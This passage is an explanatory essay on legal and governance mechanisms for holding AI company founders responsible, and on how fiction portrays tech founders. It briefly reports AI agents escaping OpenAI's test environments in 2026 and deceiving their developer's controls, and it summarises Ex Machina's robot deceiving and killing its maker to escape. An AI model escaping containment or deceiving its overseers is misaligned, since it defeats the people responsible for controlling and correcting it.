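Shareholders can sue directors who ignore serious risks, under a line of Delaware cases named after the healthcare company Caremark. Shareholders sued its directors after illegal payments to doctors cost the company about $250 million. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. He also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

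A shareholder must show either that the directors made no attempt to set up such a system or that they consciously ignored the information it produced. In both cases the directors must have known they were failing in their duties, so carelessness is not enough. The case is usually a derivative suit, so any compensation goes to the company rather than to the people it injured.

Judges have allowed more of these claims to proceed since 2019, mostly where a company neglected a danger central to its business. That year, the Delaware Supreme Court revived a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no regular way of hearing about safety problems. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after the two 737 MAX crashes and settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

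Shareholders can sue a founder even when the founder controls the board. Meta's shareholders accused Zuckerberg and other directors of letting the company violate a 2012 privacy order, a violation that led to a $5 billion federal fine. The defendants settled for $190 million after the trial began in July 2025. But the shareholders sued years after users had lost control of their data.

This delay is hard to avoid. A derivative suit seeks compensation for a loss, so shareholders normally have to wait until the company suffers one. They also need documents showing what the directors knew, which are easier to obtain once an accident has led to an official investigation. In the earlier example of a release with a one in a thousand chance of disaster, shareholders would have nothing to sue over 999 times out of 1,000. The threat of a lawsuit can still persuade directors to ask about safety before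 an accident, but it pushes them more to monitor a risk than to reduce it.

Model safety is as central to Anthropic and OpenAI as food safety was to Blue Bell, and Delaware law governs both AI companies. But Caremark claims mainly concern illegal conduct. In 2009 a Delaware judge refused to extend them to Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages, because taking business risks is part of a board's job. Directors who studied and then approved a dangerous but lawful release would therefore probably not be liable. AI laws may indirectly widen directors' duty of oversight, since a board would be overlooking illegal conduct if it ignored signs that its company was hiding incidents from regulators.

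Officers of Delaware corporations have also had this duty since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's. A founder who was chief executive and kept serious warnings from the board could therefore be liable even if the other directors were not. SpaceX's shareholders would struggle to bring a comparable claim because the company adopted a 3% threshold for derivative suits under Texas law.

### Personal responsibility in food and banking

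American criminal law sometimes punishes an executive who neither intended nor knew about a violation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In January 1972 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse. He passed the problem to subordinates he trusted, but inspectors found rodents in the warehouse again in March. A jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975).

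Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he had not done so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. The offence was keeping food where rodents could contaminate it, so the government could prosecute before anyone fell ill.

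Prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly, and the penalties vary widely. Park paid a $250 fine. In 2007 three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misleading labelling and paid $34.5 million between them, but none went to prison. The egg producers Austin and Peter DeCoster were each sentenced to three months in prison after their company's eggs caused a national salmonella outbreak. An appeals court upheld their sentences in 2016, rejecting the argument that prison was unfair without proof that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

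Founder control would make such a case easier to prove. A hired manager might plausibly say that the board had refused to pay for repairs, but a founder who appoints the board could hardly claim to be powerless. The case would be harder to prove against a founder who kept the votes but gave up any role in management, because the doctrine depends on a person's position in the company, not their shares.

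The doctrine is hard to use against AI founders mainly because it requires a suitable offence. Food and drug law creates one, but no federal law makes it a crime to release an AI model without adequate safeguards. Congress would have to create that offence and define "adequate". Experts may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are good enough, which is harder to judge than whether food has been contaminated by rodent droppings. A clearer offence, such as releasing a model without completing a required test, would be fairer to the founder but would not cover dangers that the test missed.

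Britain's Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016, after regulators had struggled to hold individuals responsible for the 2008 financial crisis because committees had made so many of the decisions. A regulator must approve people before they take a bank's top jobs, and each person has a written statement of their responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of how those responsibilities fit together.

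To penalise a manager for a bank's misconduct, the regulator must prove that:

- the bank broke a rule
- the manager was responsible for that part of the business
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken

The regulator can fine bank managers or ban them from the industry without proving that they were dishonest. Parliament abandoned an earlier plan to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably. Managers can also go to prison for up to seven years for a reckless decision, but only if it causes a bank to fail.

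The two best-known early fines were for breaches of the personal conduct rules that accompany this duty. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. He had not properly checked a supplier's assurances before TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that was not ready, which left many unable to use their accounts. His case is a useful precedent for AI because he was personally responsible for judging whether complex software was fit to launch. But the fine came five years after the failure and was far smaller than the £48.65 million that TSB itself paid.

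An AI version would need detailed rules for companies to follow and a regulator that licensed developers and could reject unsuitable managers. The regulator would find it hard at first to judge what counts as "reasonable steps", because frontier AI companies have written most of the industry's safety practices themselves. Still, it could refuse to approve a founder as chief executive no matter how many votes the founder held. American regulators used a similar power to bar Elizabeth Holmes from running a laboratory without having to prove fraud.

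### What AI laws require in December 2026

The main AI safety laws impose their duties on companies. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already apply, while New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table covers the rules for the most capable models.

| Law | When companies must report serious incidents | Protection for staff who report dangers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
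| California, SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury | Bans retaliation against staff who manage the gravest risks | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Within 72 hours | None in the act, but state labour law applies | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| European Union, AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Applies the EU's general whistleblower law | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

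None of these laws requires a company to name the person who decided to release a model. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance, but a company can comply by referring to a committee. Europe's code of practice goes further, since signatories are expected to assign responsibility for the most serious risks at each level of management. Companies can use the code to show that they are following the AI Act, but signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025.

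Founders don't pay the fines personally either. The European act can penalise an individual who is the "provider" of a model, but at a frontier AI company the provider is the corporation. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, California's maximum fine for one violation is about ten minutes of revenue, whereas the European maximum is $1.5 billion. The European fine would noticeably reduce the value of a founder's shares, but every other investor would bear the loss too.

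California and New York can penalise a company for failing to publish or report what the law requires, or for misleading the public, but neither state's law lets it block a release simply because a model is dangerous. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the AI Act to fine a company or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. A founder's votes can't block such an order, although the company could still offer the model outside the EU.

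What a company must report depends on how the law defines an incident. Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The AI agents that escaped OpenAI's test environments in the summer of 2026 are not known to have injured anyone, so whether SB 53 required a report probably depended on how the company judged their deception. The reporting deadline also runs from when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI took about two months to understand what its engineers had noticed.

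### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who can tell a regulator that a founder is hiding an incident. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. The protection applies if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, so they can report such a danger even if the company has broken no rule.

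Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates. Directors and officers receive the reports at least quarterly, but a report accusing one of them does not go to that person. Without this exception, a founder who controls the company might be the first to read a complaint about his or her own conduct. If employees show that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

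The protection still has large gaps. It doesn't cover contractors, most engineers whose jobs don't involve critical risks, or going straight to a journalist. European law allows public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when the public faces imminent danger. Legal rights also help little if nobody acts on the complaint, as David Lochridge found after OceanGate fired him.

Companies can also use money to discourage staff from speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Employees whose savings are mostly in company shares still have a reason to stay silent, because a safety scandal would reduce the shares' value.

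### Testing "Who Can Say No?"

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that every AI developer, investor, regulator and user answer three questions in public, to make someone responsible before an accident happens. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for going ahead? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

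Courts and regulators would reject any answer that lacks a named person, a date, or a number that others can verify. The answer must also describe a means of stopping that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has done either. A company could no longer give a vague answer, such as that an "appropriate" governance body approves its releases.

Before each important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether it could still reverse the decision, and would later add the outcome. A public summary would name anyone who overrode a warning but keep the objectors anonymous. Decisions about training and testing would need records too, because they may make a launch almost inevitable by the time the model is ready for release.

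An independent team in each laboratory would have the same access as employees. All participating companies would pay into a common fund for these teams, so that no company could cut off the salaries of the team supervising it. The team could halt very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The person with the authority to order a halt would not report to the chief executive.

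Each company would also publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. If AI cuts the building time from six months to two and checking still takes four, the company will have finished two newer models by the time the reviewers report on the first. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". They would have the company announce in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step. They don't treat the two times as a measure of safety, because a long review can still be a poor one.

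These measures work less well when a founder controls the board. SpaceX, for example, could meet all four requirements without limiting Musk's power. Nobody else can dismiss Musk, so the company would truthfully name him as the person who can say no. It could then give a date and the number of decisions recorded, and admit that nobody had tested a stop.

Publishing it would still be useful, because customers and regulators would know what to expect. Investors in Caremark cases often struggle to prove that directors knew about a danger, and the records could help them do so. But until there is an independent supervisor, the company keeps the records itself, so a founder might respond by keeping fewer of them or describing risky choices as routine.

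The independent team would also have to go through the board, raising a concern first with a named senior manager, then with the directors, and only then with an outside body. At a founder-controlled company, going to the board might only give the founder time to finish the release. The outside body would need to hear about urgent concerns at once and be able to order a temporary halt while the directors considered them.

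The founder would also have to agree to this arrangement, because the proposal relies on contracts until legislatures act. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a company facing an expensive halt could withdraw, restructure, or move the work to another country. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business. Musk can ignore shareholders, and SpaceX's own data centres make it less dependent on cloud providers, so insurers and large customers would have more influence over the company. To avoid penalising the first company to sign, the limits on training and release would take effect only once enough companies had signed, so reluctant founders could delay the limits by refusing to sign.

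The European Commission has the power to withdraw a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues overlook this when they say that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but not stop anything. But they are right to distinguish having a power from using it. Switzerland's financial regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

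They describe the plan as "a start, not a regime" and accept that its fixed costs would weigh most on small developers. They also assume that engineers can still shut a system down, which may not hold for a more capable one. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a professional interest in the idea. They support it with examples from other fields and with theories of governance, but acknowledge that none of the theories shows the measures would work.

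The proposal would be stronger if the law gave the named decision-maker a duty like the one British bank managers have. A founder who overrode a warning could then face a personal fine or a ban from the industry, and replacing directors would not prevent either penalty. A regulator could also act when a rule was broken, before anyone was hurt. But Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge a founder on whether he or she disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing, even if the decision turned out badly.

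## How novels and films portray the technology founder

Novelists, and later filmmakers, have imagined dangerous inventors for more than two centuries. The early inventors mostly worked alone, and nobody stopped them because nobody else knew about their work. Many of the recent ones own companies, and the people around them know about the danger but cannot or will not intervene.

### The inventor who tells no one

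Victor Frankenstein, in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, dreams of banishing disease and of the glory this would bring him. He imagines that "a new species would bless me as its creator and source". He is a university student, and all he needs for the work is family money, a private room at the top of a house and knowledge that no one else has. He keeps the work secret, so no one objects before it is finished.

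Shelley traces the harm to what Frankenstein does after his experiment succeeds. He abandons the creature as soon as it comes to life, and it turns to murder after people repeatedly reject it. When a court condemns an innocent servant for the first killing, he stays silent about the creature, partly because he expects people to think him mad. Later he starts building it a mate but destroys the unfinished body, fearing that the pair could breed and threaten humanity. He is right to consider people who never accepted the risk, but he again decides alone.

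*Frankenstein* also contains a leader whose followers overrule him. Robert Walton, the explorer who records Victor Frankenstein's story, is trying to reach the North Pole when ice traps his ship. His sailors demand that he turn south if they get free. The dying Frankenstein urges them to continue, but Walton gives in to the sailors. He commands the ship but can't sail it without a crew, much as OpenAI's directors couldn't run the company without its staff.

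Like Frankenstein, scientists in films typically pursue dangerous knowledge in secret, beyond the control of universities and colleagues. *Of power maniacs and unethical geniuses* (Weingart, Muhl and Pansegrau, 2003) found this pattern in an analysis of 222 films. *Chemists and their Craft in Fiction Film* (Weingart, 2006) adds that the researchers identified about 400 films about science, chose their sample from eight decades mainly according to which films they could obtain, and coded it using about 120 categories.

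About a fifth of the films showed secret research in private basements, and 51% showed science in conflict with ethical values. In films about chemistry, only a quarter of the discoveries were harmless. More than half were dangerous by accident, so less than a quarter were dangerous because someone meant harm. Weingart warns that these percentages describe only the sample. Students did most of the coding, and the team rarely checked whether two people would code the same film alike. The results he reports also concern scientists and do not show how many of them had founded or owned a company.

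### The owner who hires the scientists

The lone scientist and the business owner already appeared together in Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), so the business owner did not simply replace the scientist. *From Mary Shelley to Netflix* describes the film's tormented inventor, Rotwang, who builds a robot to spread chaos, and the man who owns the city.

In Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990), the owner is more important than the scientist. John Hammond, who is not a scientist himself, raises the money for InGen and hires a geneticist, Henry Wu, to recreate dinosaurs for a theme park. Hammond wants profit, and he tells Wu that he chose entertainment over medicine because governments interfere with the price of drugs but not with the price of entertainment. He also builds the park on an island off Costa Rica. Regulators barely appear in the story because Hammond has designed his business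 to avoid them.

In Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park*, the geneticist Henry Wu proposes replacing the dinosaurs with slower, tamer versions, but the park's founder, John Hammond, refuses because visitors will want real dinosaurs. The mathematician Ian Malcolm predicts that such a complicated system will escape its owner's control. Crichton largely agrees with Malcolm, but the disaster also depends on an aggrieved programmer who switches off the security systems to steal embryos for a rival company. Treating him better might have delayed the disaster.

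Steven Spielberg's 1993 film Jurassic Park makes Hammond much more likeable than the novel does. He wants to delight children, and by the end he accepts that the park should not open. The film also shows a check on the founder failing. Donald Gennaro, a lawyer for the investors, can close the park if experts aren't satisfied that it is safe, but the investors would profit from letting the project continue. When he sees a living dinosaur, he predicts that the park will make a fortune.

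Hammond was still an unusual character two decades later. In *Frankenstein 2.0*, Meyer, Cserer and Schmidt (2013) compared 470 scenes from 48 films about creating artificial life. They searched film databases for terms such as "synthetic life" and "genome", and apart from a few classics they included only films that had earned more than $10 million worldwide. Thirty-five of the films had some connection with synthetic biology, which designs and builds new biological systems, and the other 13 served as a comparison.

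In those 35 films, the researchers counted eight independent scientists, eight employees who secretly pursued their own projects and ten who followed orders. They also counted 11 research teams and nine companies that drove the research. They name only four entrepreneurs who fully manage their own companies, including Hammond and Eldon Tyrell, who makes artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. They found a broader shift from the isolated genius to the scientist employed by a business, so their study is better evidence about corporate science than about founders.

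Blame also seems to become harder to assign as more people are involved. Filmmakers usually held lone scientists responsible and often had them die at the end. Employed scientists tended to realise they had gone too far and tried to destroy what they had made. When a team or a company did the work, filmmakers often left it unclear who was responsible. Meyer and colleagues point out that most of the scientists in *Jurassic Park* leave the island for the weekend just before the catastrophe. British bank regulators also had difficulty assigning blame after the 2008 financial crisis.

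### Founders with money, data and a president's attention

In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2015), the scientist and the owner are the same man. Nathan Bateman wrote the code for the world's dominant search engine as a boy and now builds conscious robots at a remote estate. He wants to be the person who creates artificial intelligence, and says its arrival was inevitable and only the timing was uncertain. Sam Altman told Elon Musk much the same in 2015, but Nathan does not claim that he would be safer than a rival.

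Nathan's power comes from his wealth, the locked doors of his house and the data he has taken from his company's users and from people's phones. The only human who challenges him is Caleb, a young employee he chose partly because Caleb has no family. Caleb signs a strict secrecy agreement before he learns what he must keep secret. When he first hears about the project, he says that creating a conscious machine belongs to "the history of gods". Nathan later repeats the remark as though Caleb had called him a god. Garland shows here how an admirer can inflate a founder's opinion of himself without meaning to.

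In *Ex Machina*, the main opposition to the founder, Nathan, comes from Ava, a robot he keeps locked up and plans to replace with a newer model. She wins Caleb's sympathy, escapes with his help, kills Nathan with another robot's help and leaves Caleb trapped. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* cites humanities scholars who read Ava as a machine built to satisfy a male fantasy who then seeks independence from her maker. On that reading, the harm comes from how Nathan treats her. But it also matters that nobody else could inspect his work, and the film never shows the company's directors or investors.

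Like Nathan, most AI scientists in influential films are men. *Who Makes AI?* (2023), by Stephen Cave and colleagues, examined 142 influential films about AI released between 1920 and 2020 and found 116 AI scientists in 86 of them. Only nine, or 8%, were women. The study counts people who build AI, whether or not they own the company, so it can't show how often founders appear. It does suggest that audiences have mostly seen men in charge of this technology.

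In Adam McKay's *Don't Look Up* (2021), a technology founder changes the government's response to a hazard he did not create. Two astronomers discover that a comet will destroy life on Earth, and the American government launches a mission to deflect it. Peter Isherwell, who runs a phone company and is one of the president's biggest donors, then finds that the comet contains trillions of dollars' worth of minerals. The president recalls the mission so that his company's drones can break up the comet and bring down the pieces.

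Isherwell says the comet's minerals will end poverty. When the astronomer Randall Mindy asks whether other scientists have reviewed the plan, and whether Isherwell is approaching it as a businessman, Isherwell takes offence and tells Mindy that an algorithm has predicted he will die alone. The drones fail and the comet hits Earth. McKay blames a founder's untested technology and a president who would rather believe a donor than an astronomer. He also shows the moment a donor changes a president's mind, which disclosure forms almost never record. This makes the donor's influence much clearer than in any real case of lobbying, and viewers could easily overestimate how often politicians decide this way.

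### Acting on behalf of the world

Neal Stephenson treats his founder more kindly in the novel *Termination Shock* (2021). T.R. Schmidt, a Texan billionaire who owns a chain of truck stops, builds an enormous gun on his ranch to fire sulphur into the stratosphere and cool the planet. He wants to protect low-lying places from the sea, including property around Houston. Money, land and government inaction give him all the power he needs, so shareholder votes play no part. Rulers and officials from the Netherlands, Venice and Singapore come to see the gun because they need the cooling it offers.

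The strongest objection comes from India, which fears that the sulphur will weaken the rains over Punjab and sends a martial artist to attack the gun. In Stephenson's account, the harm comes from the unequal effects of cooling, however good Schmidt's intentions are. The novel's title refers to a further danger. If a large cooling programme ended suddenly, temperatures would quickly rise towards the level they would have reached without it. A founder who starts such a programme alone would therefore make it dangerous for anyone else to stop it.

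Jesse Armstrong's television film *Mountainhead* (2025) centres on four rich technology businessmen, three of them billionaires, rather than a scientist. Ven Parish owns a social network with billions of users and has released tools that let them make convincing fake videos. The videos set off killings and financial panic around the world. Ven wants to keep the tools running and to be admired for them, and his power comes from owning the network. Jeff Abredazi, a rival founder, has an AI system that can identify the fakes, but he won't sell it to Ven on Ven's terms, and his fortune grows as the violence spreads.

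When Jeff resists, the other three decide to kill him, having persuaded themselves that their plans matter more than one man's life. One of them, Randall, has cancer and hopes that faster technological progress will let him live on in a computer. He defends the decision with bits of philosophy. The three trap Jeff in a sauna, and he saves himself by agreeing to a deal. Armstrong blames the release of the tools and the isolation of men who watch the results on their phones from a mountain house. Only Jeff could quickly reduce the harm, but even he treats the solution as something to bargain with.

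### *Artificial*

Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial* portrays a real founder, Sam Altman, played by Andrew Garfield. It dramatises OpenAI's rise and Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. In November, Heath (2026) confirmed in *New 'Artificial' trailer* that the film is due in American cinemas on 25 December 2026.

Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon-owned MGM was fast-tracking *Artificial*, a film about OpenAI. In late February 2026, Amazon signed a multiyear partnership with OpenAI, and it was also investing $50 billion in the company. In June, Amazon MGM dropped the nearly finished film, which had cost $40 million. The studio said the film would "be better served if it were released by a different studio", according to Coyle (2026), in *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon*.

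Amazon denied that the film's subject or its caustic portrayal of Altman influenced its decision to drop *Artificial*, TheWrap reported. It declined to say specifically why another studio would suit the film better (The A.V. Club, *Amazon abruptly drops Luca Guadagnino's movie about new "strategic partner" Sam Altman*). Altman said that he had played no part in the decision and had never spoken to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, about it (Welch, 2026, *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon’s Decision*). Netflix and Focus Features passed on the film. Neon, an independent distributor, announced on 30 June that it had bought the worldwide rights, and the film premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October.

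Festival critics describe *Artificial* as a film about personal loyalty more than technology. Its central character is Ilya Sutskever, an earnest researcher whom Sam Altman charms away from Google. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* compares Altman to a Bond villain who puts speed before safety, and describes the film as a study of the cult of personality around such men. Yorke (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times*, identifies Mira Murati and Sutskever's former professor Geoffrey Hinton as the voices of reason. Hinton is played by Mark Rylance, who also played Isherwell in *Don't Look Up*.

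Critics disagree about how grim *Artificial* is. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, finds it both despairing and exhilarating. Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, contrasts it with David Fincher's *The Social Network* (2010), which portrays Mark Zuckerberg as recognisably human and driven by the feeling that others looked down on him. Ryan thinks *Artificial* is closer to *The Wolf of Wall Street*, a film about a fraudulent stockbroker, except that here the party-loving antihero is in charge of humanity's future.

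This framing simplifies the history in two ways. It presents the story as a contest between speed and safety, which favours one explanation of Altman's dismissal, although the board's own investigators attributed it to a loss of trust. It also makes Altman an open villain, the one character who, according to Yorke, never pretends to be benevolent. Such a character is easier to judge than the real Altman, whose co-founders, in the 2017 emails, could not work out what he really wanted.

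### What writers see clearly and what they leave out

Fiction is good at showing how founders justify themselves. A novelist can show a founder persuading himself, while a company's emails preserve only what its founders chose to write to one another. Frankenstein wants to cure disease, Isherwell in *Don't Look Up* wants to end poverty, and Schmidt in *Termination Shock* wants to hold back the sea. These aims are worthwhile, but none of the men consults the people who would bear the risk.

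Fiction also shows people deferring to founders when they face no threat. In the film *Jurassic Park*, the lawyer Gennaro forgets his inspection when he sees a dinosaur. In *Ex Machina*, Caleb is flattered that Nathan, the founder of the company he works for, chose him. OceanGate's board was similarly silent, and a table of voting rights would not explain why.

Fiction is much less informative about where a founder's authority comes from. In most of these stories the founder owns everything, so viewers never learn that investors might have refused him extra votes or that a board might have dismissed him. Yet corporate disputes can make good drama. The dilution of a co-founder's shares is central to *The Social Network*, and Armstrong's earlier series *Succession* made board votes and a battle for shareholders' support into major plots.

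*Iron Man* (2008) even includes the case for a controlling shareholder. Tony Stark, who inherited his father's weapons company rather than founding it, stops making weapons after seeing whom they kill. The share price collapses and the board tries to lock him out, although he insists that he and his partner hold a controlling interest. He faces the pressure that Hart and Zingales describe, and the audience is on his side. Spielberg's Hammond is sympathetic because he admits his mistake, and Stephenson's Schmidt because he attempts something useful that governments have avoided.

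Regulators rarely do anything useful in these stories. Founders avoid them, buy access to the politicians who oversee them, or act before they can respond. A film about Theranos that followed this pattern would have to leave out the laboratory inspectors who ended the company's testing. Competition appears more often, but usually as theft or personal rivalry. Yorke says *Artificial* covers OpenAI's race with other companies only in general terms. A careful founder who skips one test because a rival might release first is harder to dramatise, but may be the more common danger.

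Plots also need something to go wrong, and a founder who cancels a dangerous product provides little drama. Fiction is therefore even more biased towards disaster than news reports and official investigations are.

### Does fiction change opinion or policy?

Researchers know little about whether these stories change what people think. Weingart wrote that "we know next to nothing" about the effect of films on attitudes to science, and Meyer and colleagues called the effect of synthetic biology films largely unexplored. Crichton played down the influence of *Jurassic Park*, arguing that only 8 to 15% of Americans had seen it, but his figure leaves out people who know the story without having seen the film.

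Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought science fiction influenced public views of AI more than anything else. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, and complained that such stories make AI's programmers invisible. If they are right, the best-known AI story draws attention to the machine and away from whoever decided to build it. But the interviews recorded experts' beliefs about the public, and did not measure whether films changed anyone's views.

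Journalists borrow from fiction. In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with an entirely synthetic genome, weeks before the release of *Splice*, a film about two scientists who secretly create a hybrid creature. Meyer and colleagues note that the German newspaper *Die Zeit* opened an article about the bacterium with scenes from the film. This shows how reporters explain a new technology, but not whether readers became more worried about it.

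Surveys can give better evidence of a film's effect on opinion. In a 2004 study of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about a climate disaster, Anthony Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen it were more concerned about climate change than those who had not. But viewers chose to see the film, and some may have been more concerned already. No comparable study has shown that a film about a founder made people want stricter limits on founders.

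The evidence that films influence policy is mostly anecdotal. Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016) recounts that President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, and asked his top general whether it could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was worse than Reagan thought. About 15 months later, Reagan signed a directive on computer security. In 2023 an aide to President Biden told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about before he signed his order on AI safety. Biden's staff were already working on the order, so the film can have had only a small effect, whereas Reagan's question seems to have started an inquiry.

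Fiction can inspire founders as well as warn them. Luke Iseman has said that *Termination Shock* was part of his inspiration for Make Sunsets, the company that releases sulphur dioxide from balloons.
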